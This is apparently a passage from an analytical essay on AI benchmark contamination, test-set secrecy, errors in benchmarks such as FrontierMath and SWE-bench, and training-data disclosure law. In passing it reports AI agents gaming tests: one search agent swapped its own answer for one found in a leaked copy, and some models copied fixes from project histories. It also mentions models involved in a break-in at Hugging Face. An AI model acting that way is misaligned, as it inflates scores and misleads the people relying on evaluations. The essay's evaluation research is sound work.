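Researchers have also looked for contamination by checking whether models do worse on questions about events after their training ended. Such a drop is weak evidence unless it appears with several kinds of question, because it depends heavily on how the questions are written. *Test of Time*, by Zhang, Dev and colleagues, compared fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from some texts with questions that a language model had written from the same texts. The two sets gave very different patterns over time.

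Some test makers keep adding new questions, which leaves less time for models to be trained on each one. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) reports that LiveBench adds questions from recent sources every month.

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. A tester can rename the people in a word problem, change the numbers or add an irrelevant sentence. If the model gets the original right and the altered version wrong, it may have relied on memory or on a familiar template. Angulo and colleagues recommend that testers choose the alterations before they see any scores, and report results for both versions with margins of error. The alterations mustn't make the question harder, but this is difficult to guarantee because an irrelevant sentence can confuse people too.

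They also suggest publishing the procedure that generates the questions, so that anyone can produce a fresh set. This should work well against models memorising particular answers. I'm less convinced by their claim that it prevents distributional contamination, because a developer could use the same procedure to generate a million practice questions.

### Answers found during the test

All of these methods concern what a model learned before the test. A model that can search the web may find the answers during the test, even if the test came out after its training ended. In 2025, Han and colleagues studied this in three search agents from Perplexity, an AI search company. A search agent is a system in which a model carries out a task in several steps by searching for pages and reading them. The researchers checked whether an agent's sources included a Hugging Face copy of the test it was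 taking.

This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.9% to 4.2% in GPQA, and about 1% in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One agent worked out its own answer, then found the one in the leaked copy and gave that instead.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Perplexity's Sonar Pro was over 10 points more accurate on the affected questions than on the others, and its Deep Research agent was 20 points more accurate. To check whether those questions were just easier, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the agents the affected questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%, so the leaked copies had helped. GPQA was a partial exception. The agents did no better on its affected questions than on the others, and their overall scores hardly changed even without any web search. They could already answer most of its questions by themselves, so they had less to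 gain from finding the answers online.

The effect on the whole score was small. If the 15% means percentage points, leaks affecting 3.4% of the questions added about half a point. Han and colleagues argue that small differences can decide which model leads a ranking, and mention two OpenAI models that were 2.2 points apart on Humanity's Last Exam, though half a point wouldn't have reversed their order. But their method only detected leaks from Hugging Face pages with the test's name in the address, so it will have missed others. The result also doesn't apply to all search agents. Those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

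The problem can be much larger with older tests. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six medical tests to Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, and used another model to check whether the pages it read contained the answers. The agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a collection of exam questions from 2022, but to fewer than 1% of those in MedXpertQA, published in 2025. Exam questions like those in MedMCQA appear on many revision websites and forums, so blocking Hugging Face wouldn't have helped much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from MedQA, another older test.

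Wang and colleagues say that such leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%, but the evidence for that figure is weak. The figure seems to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent got 24.8% of them right, compared with 20.8% of the 77 for which its searches found no suspicious web address. But it found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points to its score. The two groups may also have differed in difficulty, or the gap may be due to chance.

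MedMCQA gives a better estimate. The agent's accuracy was about 97.5% on questions where it found the answer and mostly between 84% and 90% on the rest. If it would have done about as well on the leaked questions without the leak as it did on the rest, the formula gives an inflation of roughly 2 to 3 points. So even a very widespread leak may not raise a score much when the model can already answer most of the questions.

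Testers can block websites that host test sets, search the agent's logs for the exact questions, and publish the logs so that other people can check them. However, publishing the logs may spread the questions and answers further. Blocking pages by date is also unreliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines tests that ask a model to "predict" past events using only pages from before the events happened. It finds search engines' date filters insufficient for these tests and recommends stronger safeguards or a stored copy of the web from the right date.

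New questions don't solve the problem either, because an agent can find an answer as soon as someone posts it. Disconnecting the agent from the internet solves it, but the test then no longer measures the product people use. Web search roughly tripled the Perplexity Deep Research agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, and most of that gain remained when Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face. For agents whose main purpose is research, a stored copy of the web with the test removed would be a reasonable compromise.

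The people who publish a test set can't promise that later scores won't reflect answers the model obtained, because that risk depends on what the model could reach during each test. Angulo and colleagues therefore want whoever reports a score to state whether the model had network access, whether anyone read its logs, and whether anyone monitored the test environment from outside. Isolation can fail, as it did in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, although accounts disagree on whether the OpenAI models involved were trying to get the answers.

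## What does a secret test set hide, and when is secrecy justified?

Keeping a test set secret prevents many leaks, but it also stops outsiders from noticing mistakes in the questions and answers. Such mistakes are common. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which experts regraded models' answers to physics tests, distinguishes three reasons a model can lose a point. The model may be wrong, the grading software may reject a correct answer written in an unfamiliar form, or the test itself may be defective, with a wrong official answer or a missing assumption. Only the first should count against the model, but a published score combines all three.

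### What audits of public tests found

SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming tasks taken from open-source projects. A model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and has to fix the bug without seeing the tests used to check the fix. OpenAI made the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older collection and keeping those that seemed sound.

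OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the tasks. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the full set. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, and some of those may have tests that accept bad fixes.

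In about 49 of the 82 faulty tasks, the tests required a particular way of fixing the bug. One required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a programmer who chose a different name would fail. In another 26 or so, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. If a model without inside knowledge failed all 82, it could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to improve without that knowledge.

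The faulty tasks also helped expose contamination, because a model has probably seen the answer if it passes a test that an uninformed solver would almost certainly fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a setting that appears in the software's later release notes but not in the task.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, five to a task, identified 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

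The errors in SWE-bench Pro can raise scores as well as lower them. For 9.4% of the tasks, the fault the engineers chose most often was a test so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. This may help explain how models scored 80.3% on a benchmark where about 30% of the tasks are broken. Cheating could also have contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

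OpenAI's own models are scored on both tests, so it has an interest in blaming their failures on the tests. But anyone who doubts its examples can check the tasks, which are public.

Outsiders can also audit a public test without its makers' help. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for scientific research, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Using an AI agent that searches the scientific literature, with human experts checking a sample, it estimated that about 29% of the official answers conflicted with published research. The test's makers had told reviewers that they needn't fully verify an answer if this would take more than five minutes. They later ran their own expert review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and reported that the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Experts may never agree on an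 exact figure.

### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, criticise Humanity's Last Exam for keeping only questions that five chosen models had failed, which they consider unfair to those models. The rule also favours questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose that 5% of the submitted questions have wrong answers, and that the models can solve 80% of the sound ones. If the makers keep only the questions the models appear to fail, the share with wrong answers becomes:

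0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 21%

A test maker can therefore start with fairly careful contributors and still end up with a poor test. The same thing happens as models improve, because faulty questions make up a growing share of those no model has solved. Secrecy doesn't prevent this, and it leaves fewer people able to notice it.

### How the errors in FrontierMath came to light

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps almost entirely private. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level. Epoch AI once estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about one problem in 20 needed correcting.

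On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch promised a thorough human review before it published new scores. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in the revised version of 12 June. These 147 problems are 42% of the original 350, about eight times the earlier estimate.

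Epoch found the errors by rechecking the problems with better tools. Outsiders couldn't have found most of them, because only 12 problems are public. One outsider did find a nonsensical formula in the first public example. The problem's author confirmed the mistake in a reply to the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, and Epoch has since corrected it on its website. Apparently nobody had reported the mistake before, even though anyone could have read the problem.

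These figures don't show that secret tests contain more errors than public ones. Epoch reviewed all its problems, while OpenAI audited only the tasks that looked suspicious or gave its model trouble. Publishing FrontierMath might not have exposed the errors much sooner, because few people can check such difficult mathematics and AI models only recently became good enough to help. But while the problems were private, only Epoch and the few people it gave access to them could look for errors.

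The errors made models look weaker than they were. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems. If each of those errors made a correct answer fail, a model that solved every problem would have scored only 62%. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Google's AI co-mathematician, a system that helps mathematicians with research, set a record on the old version by solving 23 of 48 problems, or 48%. After the revision, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Tier 4 with 88%. The errors don't explain the whole difference, because these are different systems, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports higher scores for models across the board.

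The rankings stayed similar, so the faulty version could still show which model was better. But safety decisions often depend more on a model's actual level than on its rank. If a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain score, an error like this could delay them. OpenAI says its test results inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

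Test makers can find many errors before anyone relies on the scores. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians wrote a set of research-level questions and could see one another's questions and solutions. After an AI review flagged 16 possible problems, the team revised 12 questions and removed three. They later compared their answers with the models' and corrected the answers to four more questions, in three cases to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. The final set of 100 questions is public.

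*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports similar results for 50 theorems that its creators translated into a language computers can check. Human reviewers had already approved the translations, but AI audits found mistakes in 11 of them, which the creators fixed before publication.

The keeper of a secret test can check it this way without publishing it, and so has little excuse for not doing so. One risk is that people investigate an official answer mainly when a strong model disagrees with it. They would then correct errors that had lowered the model's score and overlook errors that had raised it.

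### Trusting whoever keeps the test

Wohnig and colleagues warn that a private test gives its keeper sole control over who can take it, when the questions change and how the answers are scored. Readers of the results have to trust the keeper to treat every developer fairly, and a dispute over FrontierMath in January 2025 showed how easily a keeper can damage that trust.

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI was paying for it. It disclosed the funding only in December, around the time OpenAI announced o3 with a record score on the test. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known OpenAI was involved.

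Epoch AI replied in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions apart from a holdout set. Epoch was still preparing that set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. The contract had barred Epoch from publicly naming OpenAI as the funder without its permission. But Epoch acknowledged that it could have told contributors an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it should have been more open with them.

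Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. He said OpenAI had downloaded the problems only after finalizing its training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce. A developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by using it to choose between versions of a model. McAleese's statements therefore answered the main suspicions, but outsiders had no way to check them.

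Later results provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and on those Epoch had held back:

| | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held back the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. In Tiers 1–3, the standard error of the difference is:

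√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)) ≈ 7.6 percentage points

The 10-point gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, and the gap in Tier 4 goes the other way, which is mildly reassuring. But with so few held-back problems, the comparison could easily miss a leak that added less than about 15 points. OpenAI also had all the questions in Tiers 1–3, so the comparison can't show whether having the questions alone was an advantage. The scores are harder to interpret because they come from the version that still contained the errors.

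Epoch has since been more open about who pays it. Its *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* states at the start that Google commissioned the work and that Epoch kept editorial control. Readers can take this into account, but Epoch still earns money from companies whose products it measures.

### Advantages on a leaderboard

The operator of a ranking can also favour some developers without giving them any test answers. On Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, visitors compare responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's rules favoured a few large companies, which could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

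Reporting only the best score from several versions of a model can raise the score even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score differs a little from the version's true level by chance, and the highest of 27 will on average be about two standard errors too high.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data from the site and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models had received a combined 29.7%. Developers can use this data to learn what voters like. In one experiment, the researchers tuned a model with varying amounts of the data, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9% as they used more of it.

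The leaderboard's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. They said they had published their policy on private testing in March 2024, and that any developer could submit models for it, so a company that tested more models wasn't being treated better. They also pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions, not the leaderboard itself.

The operators are right that the 112% gain doesn't measure how much a company could improve its rank. Several of the researchers also worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. But applying the same rule to everyone doesn't remove the effect of picking the luckiest result, and a small laboratory may not be able to afford 27 versions. Publishing the number of versions each developer tested would let readers account for the effect of picking the best one, without revealing any visitor's questions.

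### When the questions themselves are dangerous

Some test questions could help people do harm if they leaked, whereas a leaked mathematics problem mostly makes the test less reliable. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. They withhold the full test from the public because its expert troubleshooting advice could help someone whose experiments with a dangerous virus keep failing. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

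Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, after removing material they considered too sensitive. The remaining questions test knowledge related to dangerous knowledge, and the researchers assume that a model's score on them gives some indication of how dangerous the model is.

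| | WMDP, published | VCT, withheld |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can verify | Each question and answer, and the score of any model they can run | The published method, and whether the reported results are consistent |
| What they have to take on trust | That knowledge of the proxy questions indicates dangerous ability | That the official answers are right and the scoring is fair |
| What a misuser would gain from the file | Probably little | Practical advice that is hard to find in one place |

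Because WMDP was published, O'Brien and colleagues were able to find and drop the biology questions that models could answer from the choices alone. Anyone without access to VCT would struggle to find a similar flaw in it.

Outsiders also can't easily tell why virologists scored low on VCT. The questions may be very hard, or many experts might dispute the official answers. The format also lowers scores, because a person has to pick out every true statement in a list to get a point. The dispute over chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam is a good reason to want an independent check of VCT's answers.

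Secrecy is easier to justify for VCT than for an ordinary test, but outsiders could still review it. Its makers could let virologists who didn't help write the test inspect all the questions and publish how often they disagree with the answers. The public would then learn a lot about the test's quality without the review revealing any laboratory advice.

### Keeping only part of a test secret

ARC Prize, a non-profit that sets visual puzzles for AI systems, divides its ARC-AGI-2 test into three groups of 120 puzzles. Anyone can study the public group. ARC Prize uses the semi-private group to test companies' models through their APIs, so the companies' servers receive the puzzles. For its prize competition, it uses the fully private group and runs entrants' programs without internet access, so the puzzles never leave its control.

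Outsiders can use the public puzzles to judge what the test measures, while the semi-private ones can be used to test models whose developers won't share the weights. Comparing a model's scores on the two groups can reveal contamination. But even the private group can leak gradually, because entrants learn a little about the hidden answers from each score. ARC Prize acknowledged this problem with its previous test, which used the same 100 private puzzles for several competitions. Wohnig and colleagues rate ARC-AGI's resistance to contamination as only partial.

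For FrontierMath, Epoch publishes a sample of problems, its code, the instructions it gives each model and the limit of a million tokens per problem. People can also read logs of the models' attempts at public problems. Outsiders can spot an unreasonable limit or a fault in the grading software, but they can't tell what the hidden problems require. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* discusses how to interpret a rise in score from 30% to 60%. The model may have started reasoning like a researcher, or the test may have contained many problems that were simpler than they looked.

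A sample tells people much more about a test's quality if the keeper chooses it at random. With errors in 42% of the problems, a random sample of 12 would contain about five faulty ones. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of finding five or more would be about one in 5,000. A dozen problems would have been enough to cast serious doubt on Epoch's early estimate, provided the checkers could recognise the errors. Epoch's own reviewers had checked a random sample and probably missed many of its errors.

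An independent keeper can also run the test, so that developers don't have to see the questions. Epoch did this with Google's AI co-mathematician, entering the FrontierMath problems and collecting the answers itself. The developers didn't see the problems or watch the system's workspaces during the test. This is much better than sending Google the questions, although the public has to trust that both organisations followed the arrangement.

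Wohnig and colleagues propose a way to check the keeper of a secret test set too. Before a test, the keeper publishes fingerprints of the questions and answers. Later, it reveals a random sample of the questions and answers, and anyone can recompute their fingerprints to confirm that the keeper didn't change them after seeing the scores. The fingerprints can't show whether the original answers were right.

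They would also retire and replace a fixed share of the questions in each round. Researchers could then study the retired questions, which would never count towards a score again. If a keeper retired a fifth of a test each round, a faulty question could affect up to five rounds of results before the public saw it, which is a long delay but better than never releasing it. The main drawback is the work of writing new questions. Wohnig and colleagues offer only a prototype, so it isn't clear whether enough experts would keep doing this.

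Publishing FrontierMath's problems after the test is retired would make sense, since a test has less value to protect once the best models solve nearly all of it. But the people who maintain a test need to secure publication rights in advance. OpenAI owns the FrontierMath problems it commissioned, and Epoch can't share them without OpenAI's written permission.

Mathematicians have also found ways to publish all the questions without weakening the test. For First Proof, the organisers collected ten problems that researchers had solved, but whose solutions they hadn't yet published, so models couldn't find the answers online. AI companies and the public then had a week to try them. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that models collectively solved at least six. However, the organisers found some proposed solutions almost impossible to check, and a set like this works only once.

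*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) has no answers to leak because it uses 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a computer checks each step. The main remaining risk is that the Lean version of a problem doesn't match what mathematicians meant, so a valid proof may solve the wrong problem.

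Public review helps catch errors in the statements. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 50 of the benchmark's 68 statements were already in Formal Conjectures, an open Google project. By October 2026, its contributors had made 511 corrections to a collection of 3,604 statements. Epoch had AI write the benchmark's other 18 statements and warns that they may contain errors.

Epoch keeps control of one part of another of its collections of unsolved problems, the program that checks solutions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) tells people who think they have a solution to email it to Epoch, which runs the program for them. If the program accepts a solution from an AI, a mathematician has to confirm it before Epoch adds it to its main chart.

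Unsolved problems make good tests only when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A computer can check a proof in mathematics, but checking a new answer about growing a virus could require doing the experiment.

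## What must developers publish, and can restricted access do the same work?

No law requires anyone to publish a test set, so Epoch can keep FrontierMath private. Developers don't have to publish their models' weights either. The European Union and California do require developers to publish a description of their training data, but not the data itself. Anyone who wants to check more than that depends on what a developer chooses to release or on some form of restricted access.

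### What Europe requires about training data

The EU's AI Act sets rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 count a model if it generates text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ calculations. A model like the smaller Olmo 3, at roughly 2.5 × 10²³, is just large enough. Article 53 of the Act gives providers four main duties:

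- write technical documentation and give it to regulators on request
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting authors who opt out of data mining
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training

Only the last of these requires providers to publish anything. The duties took effect in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

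The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. It covers every stage of training, including tuning, and asks for the following:

1. General facts: who made the model, the types of data, their approximate size, the main languages, and when the provider last collected data.
2. Sources. The provider names the large public datasets it used and describes its web crawlers. It lists the top 10% of the internet domains it copied from, ranked by how much it took (small companies list fewer). It also says whether it used licensed material, its users' data, or text generated by other models.
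3. Processing: how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

This would help some of the people who have struggled to find out what models were trained on. If a company trained an image generator on LAION-5B, the summary should name the dataset, and a researcher could then search it. Fan-fiction writers could check the list of domains for their archive.

The summary would be much less useful to anyone checking a company's own web crawl. A crawl of ten million domains would produce a list of one million, and a small site hosting somebody's medical records or a leaked answer key would probably be among the other nine million. Even for a listed domain, the summary doesn't say which pages the company used. The size bands are also very broad. One band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3's 6 trillion tokens would fall in the same band as a dataset 3,000 times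 smaller. Outsiders can't use a summary like this to find out whether a test question was in the data.

### When open models lose their exemption

The first two duties in Article 53 don't apply to developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. These developers still need a copyright policy and a training summary because, according to the Act's preamble, publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about its training data. Marcus made the same point about benchmark answers.

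Under the Commission's guidelines, a model doesn't qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption if its licence limits it to research or non-commercial use, or makes companies renegotiate once they pass a set number of users. Charging for the model also ends the exemption. The guidelines do accept narrow restrictions on dangerous uses, so a model could be open-source under the AI Act and still fail the Open Source Initiative's definition.

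A developer also loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate smaller models too. By the usual rule of thumb, the larger Olmo 3 took:

6 × 32 billion weights × 6 trillion tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ calculations

That is roughly a ninth of the threshold. Above it, the provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act itself imposes these duties, although Tse and colleagues attribute them to the EU's Code of Practice, which is a voluntary guide to complying. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that for open-weight models the Code concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release, because developers can hardly monitor the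 models afterwards.

Someone who modifies a published model can become responsible for it if the change is large enough. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's refusals in about 2,200 processor-hours. At the rate assumed earlier for a data-centre processor, that is about 3 × 10²¹ calculations, or roughly a thousandth as many. The rule makes sense for companies that substantially retrain a model, but it will miss most people who remove safeguards.

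### California's law and the challenge to it

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, free or paid, to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. The law lists twelve things to include, such as the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but not open-source models.

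Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law days before it took effect. It argued that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, so forcing it to reveal that choice takes its property without compensation. It also argued that the law compels speech and is too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. That decision didn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

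Authors and auditors can learn very little from a training-data summary vague enough to protect a company's trade secrets, but one detailed enough to check may show competitors where to find good data. Still, a company could usually say whether it trained on a pirated library without revealing how it filtered the text or in what proportions it mixed its sources, which are probably more valuable to a rival.

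Congress could override AB 2013 before the courts decide. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build models. Trahan's office named AB 2013 among the laws the bill would displace, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft, and Trahan has been rewriting the part on powerful models, the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. AB 2013 would be safer under that rule, unless Congress set a stricter requirement for training data. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

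### What these laws require about tests

None of these laws requires a developer to publish test questions. The AI Act requires a provider's technical documentation to describe the data used for training and testing. For models with systemic risk, the documentation must also give evaluation results and explain the methods. The provider gives this documentation to regulators, and developers with the open-source exemption don't have to prepare it.

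AB 2013 is less clear. It defines training to include "testing, validating, or fine tuning" a system, so a strict reading would require developers to summarise their test data too. Even then, they would not have to release the data itself. Another California law, SB 53, makes the largest developers publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part.

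It is sensible not to make developers publish test questions, because published answers reach models quickly. But lawmakers could require developers to disclose much more about how they used a test without exposing the questions. A developer could have to report whether it had the answers, how many versions of the model it tried, and whether the model could search the web during the test. Angulo and colleagues found that developers seldom report such precautions voluntarily.

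### Where the United States stands on open weights

The US federal government has never required a licence to publish a model's weights. In July 2024, under President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised against restricting open weights at that time. It recommended that the government collect evidence on their marginal risk and be ready to act if the risk grew. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, partly to spread American technology abroad, but left the choice between open and closed release to the developer.

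In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models. On 4 August, officials privately explained the testing framework to AI companies. They said that Chinese open-weight models would not go through the tests, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

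That report relies on people who described a private meeting. NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests* adds that White House spokespeople had no immediate comment. Some of the outlets carrying the story were repeating one report, which The Standard's *White House spares Chinese-developed open-weight AI models from govt safety testing* credits to Bloomberg, so the story is less well confirmed than the number of outlets suggests. An official text would settle the matter, but Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to release one.

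Hess reports that American open-weight models are exempt as well, as do Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gives a fuller account in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing people who spoke to American media. They said that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and that officials might still review an open model later if its abilities jumped. These accounts are consistent if the programme excludes open-weight models from every country.

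The exemption matters less for Chinese models than for American open-weight ones. The programme is voluntary, and a Chinese company was unlikely to give the American government an unreleased model. After release, the government can test a model without the company's permission, and CAISI, its own evaluator, tested GLM-5.3 in September. Leaving out American open-weight models is harder to defend, because testing before publication is most useful when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards, and American developers are the most likely to agree to it.

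National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said on the record at about the same time that open-source AI has a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support it. The Straits Times also reports that some officials had considered restricting open-weight models. It reports that the exemption was a setback for Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models.

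The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would put support for American open models into law. Chilson (2026) cited a discussion draft of it in testimony to a House subcommittee in June. It became a formal bill, H.R. 10152, on 27 August (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152 (119th)*, 2026). Five days later it passed a subcommittee, its sponsor announced (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). It will lapse unless the full committee, both chambers and the president approve it before the new Congress begins in January.

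The bill would require only the Commerce Department to publish anything. The department would look for barriers to using American open models, and publish assessments of the security, accuracy, censorship and potential for misuse of leading models from "foreign adversaries". These assessments would add useful public evidence, because the department could test weights that anyone can download, and other people could repeat its tests. Under the bill, the department would also compare these models with American ones on cost, adoption, capabilities and performance. The evidence would be even more useful if the department assessed American models for the same risks.

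Two House committee chairmen went further on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls China's open-weight releases a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and warns that ordinary evaluations may miss how the models behave. The chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that they also want to build a national open-weight programme with public computing power and shared evaluation facilities. An order made public in October had already barred DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies.

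American officials mostly disagree about whose open models people should use, and much less about whether companies should publish weights. A ban on federal use also does nothing about misuse, since it doesn't apply to a criminal who has a copy of GLM-5.3.

### How much developers disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build a model, the model itself and its use. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 in May 2024. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so the fall overstates how much individual companies reduced their disclosure. But Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, which is too much for the scoring changes alone to explain.

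Training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about. The first edition, in October 2023, gives a sense of the differences between subjects, although it is old and covered only ten companies:

| Subject | Share of available points, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Training data | 20% |
| Access to the model | 57% |
| What the model can do, including evaluations | 62% |
| Risks, including evaluations | 24% |

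Developers were more willing to publish evaluations of what their models could do than of the harm those models might cause. An obvious reason is that capability results also help sell the product.

Publishing weights doesn't guarantee disclosure about anything else. Among developers that publish weights, IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs 66 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, but DeepSeek scored only 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. Among developers whose main models were closed, Writer scored 72, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. Outsiders can test DeepSeek's weights in ways they can't test Claude, but they had less documentation of how DeepSeek made its model.

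The index also measures disclosure rather than good conduct, so a company that described its careless data collection could outscore a careful company that disclosed nothing. Ai2, which publishes more than almost anyone, wasn't among the 13 companies it scored.

### What can stand in for publication

When a developer won't or shouldn't publish something, outsiders may still be allowed to check it through restricted access. How much the public can rely on their findings depends on who chooses them and whether they can report unfavorable results.

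| Arrangement | Who usually chooses the checker | What the checker may publish | What only public release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer | What its agreement with the developer allows | Tests by people the developer didn't think of, or didn't want |
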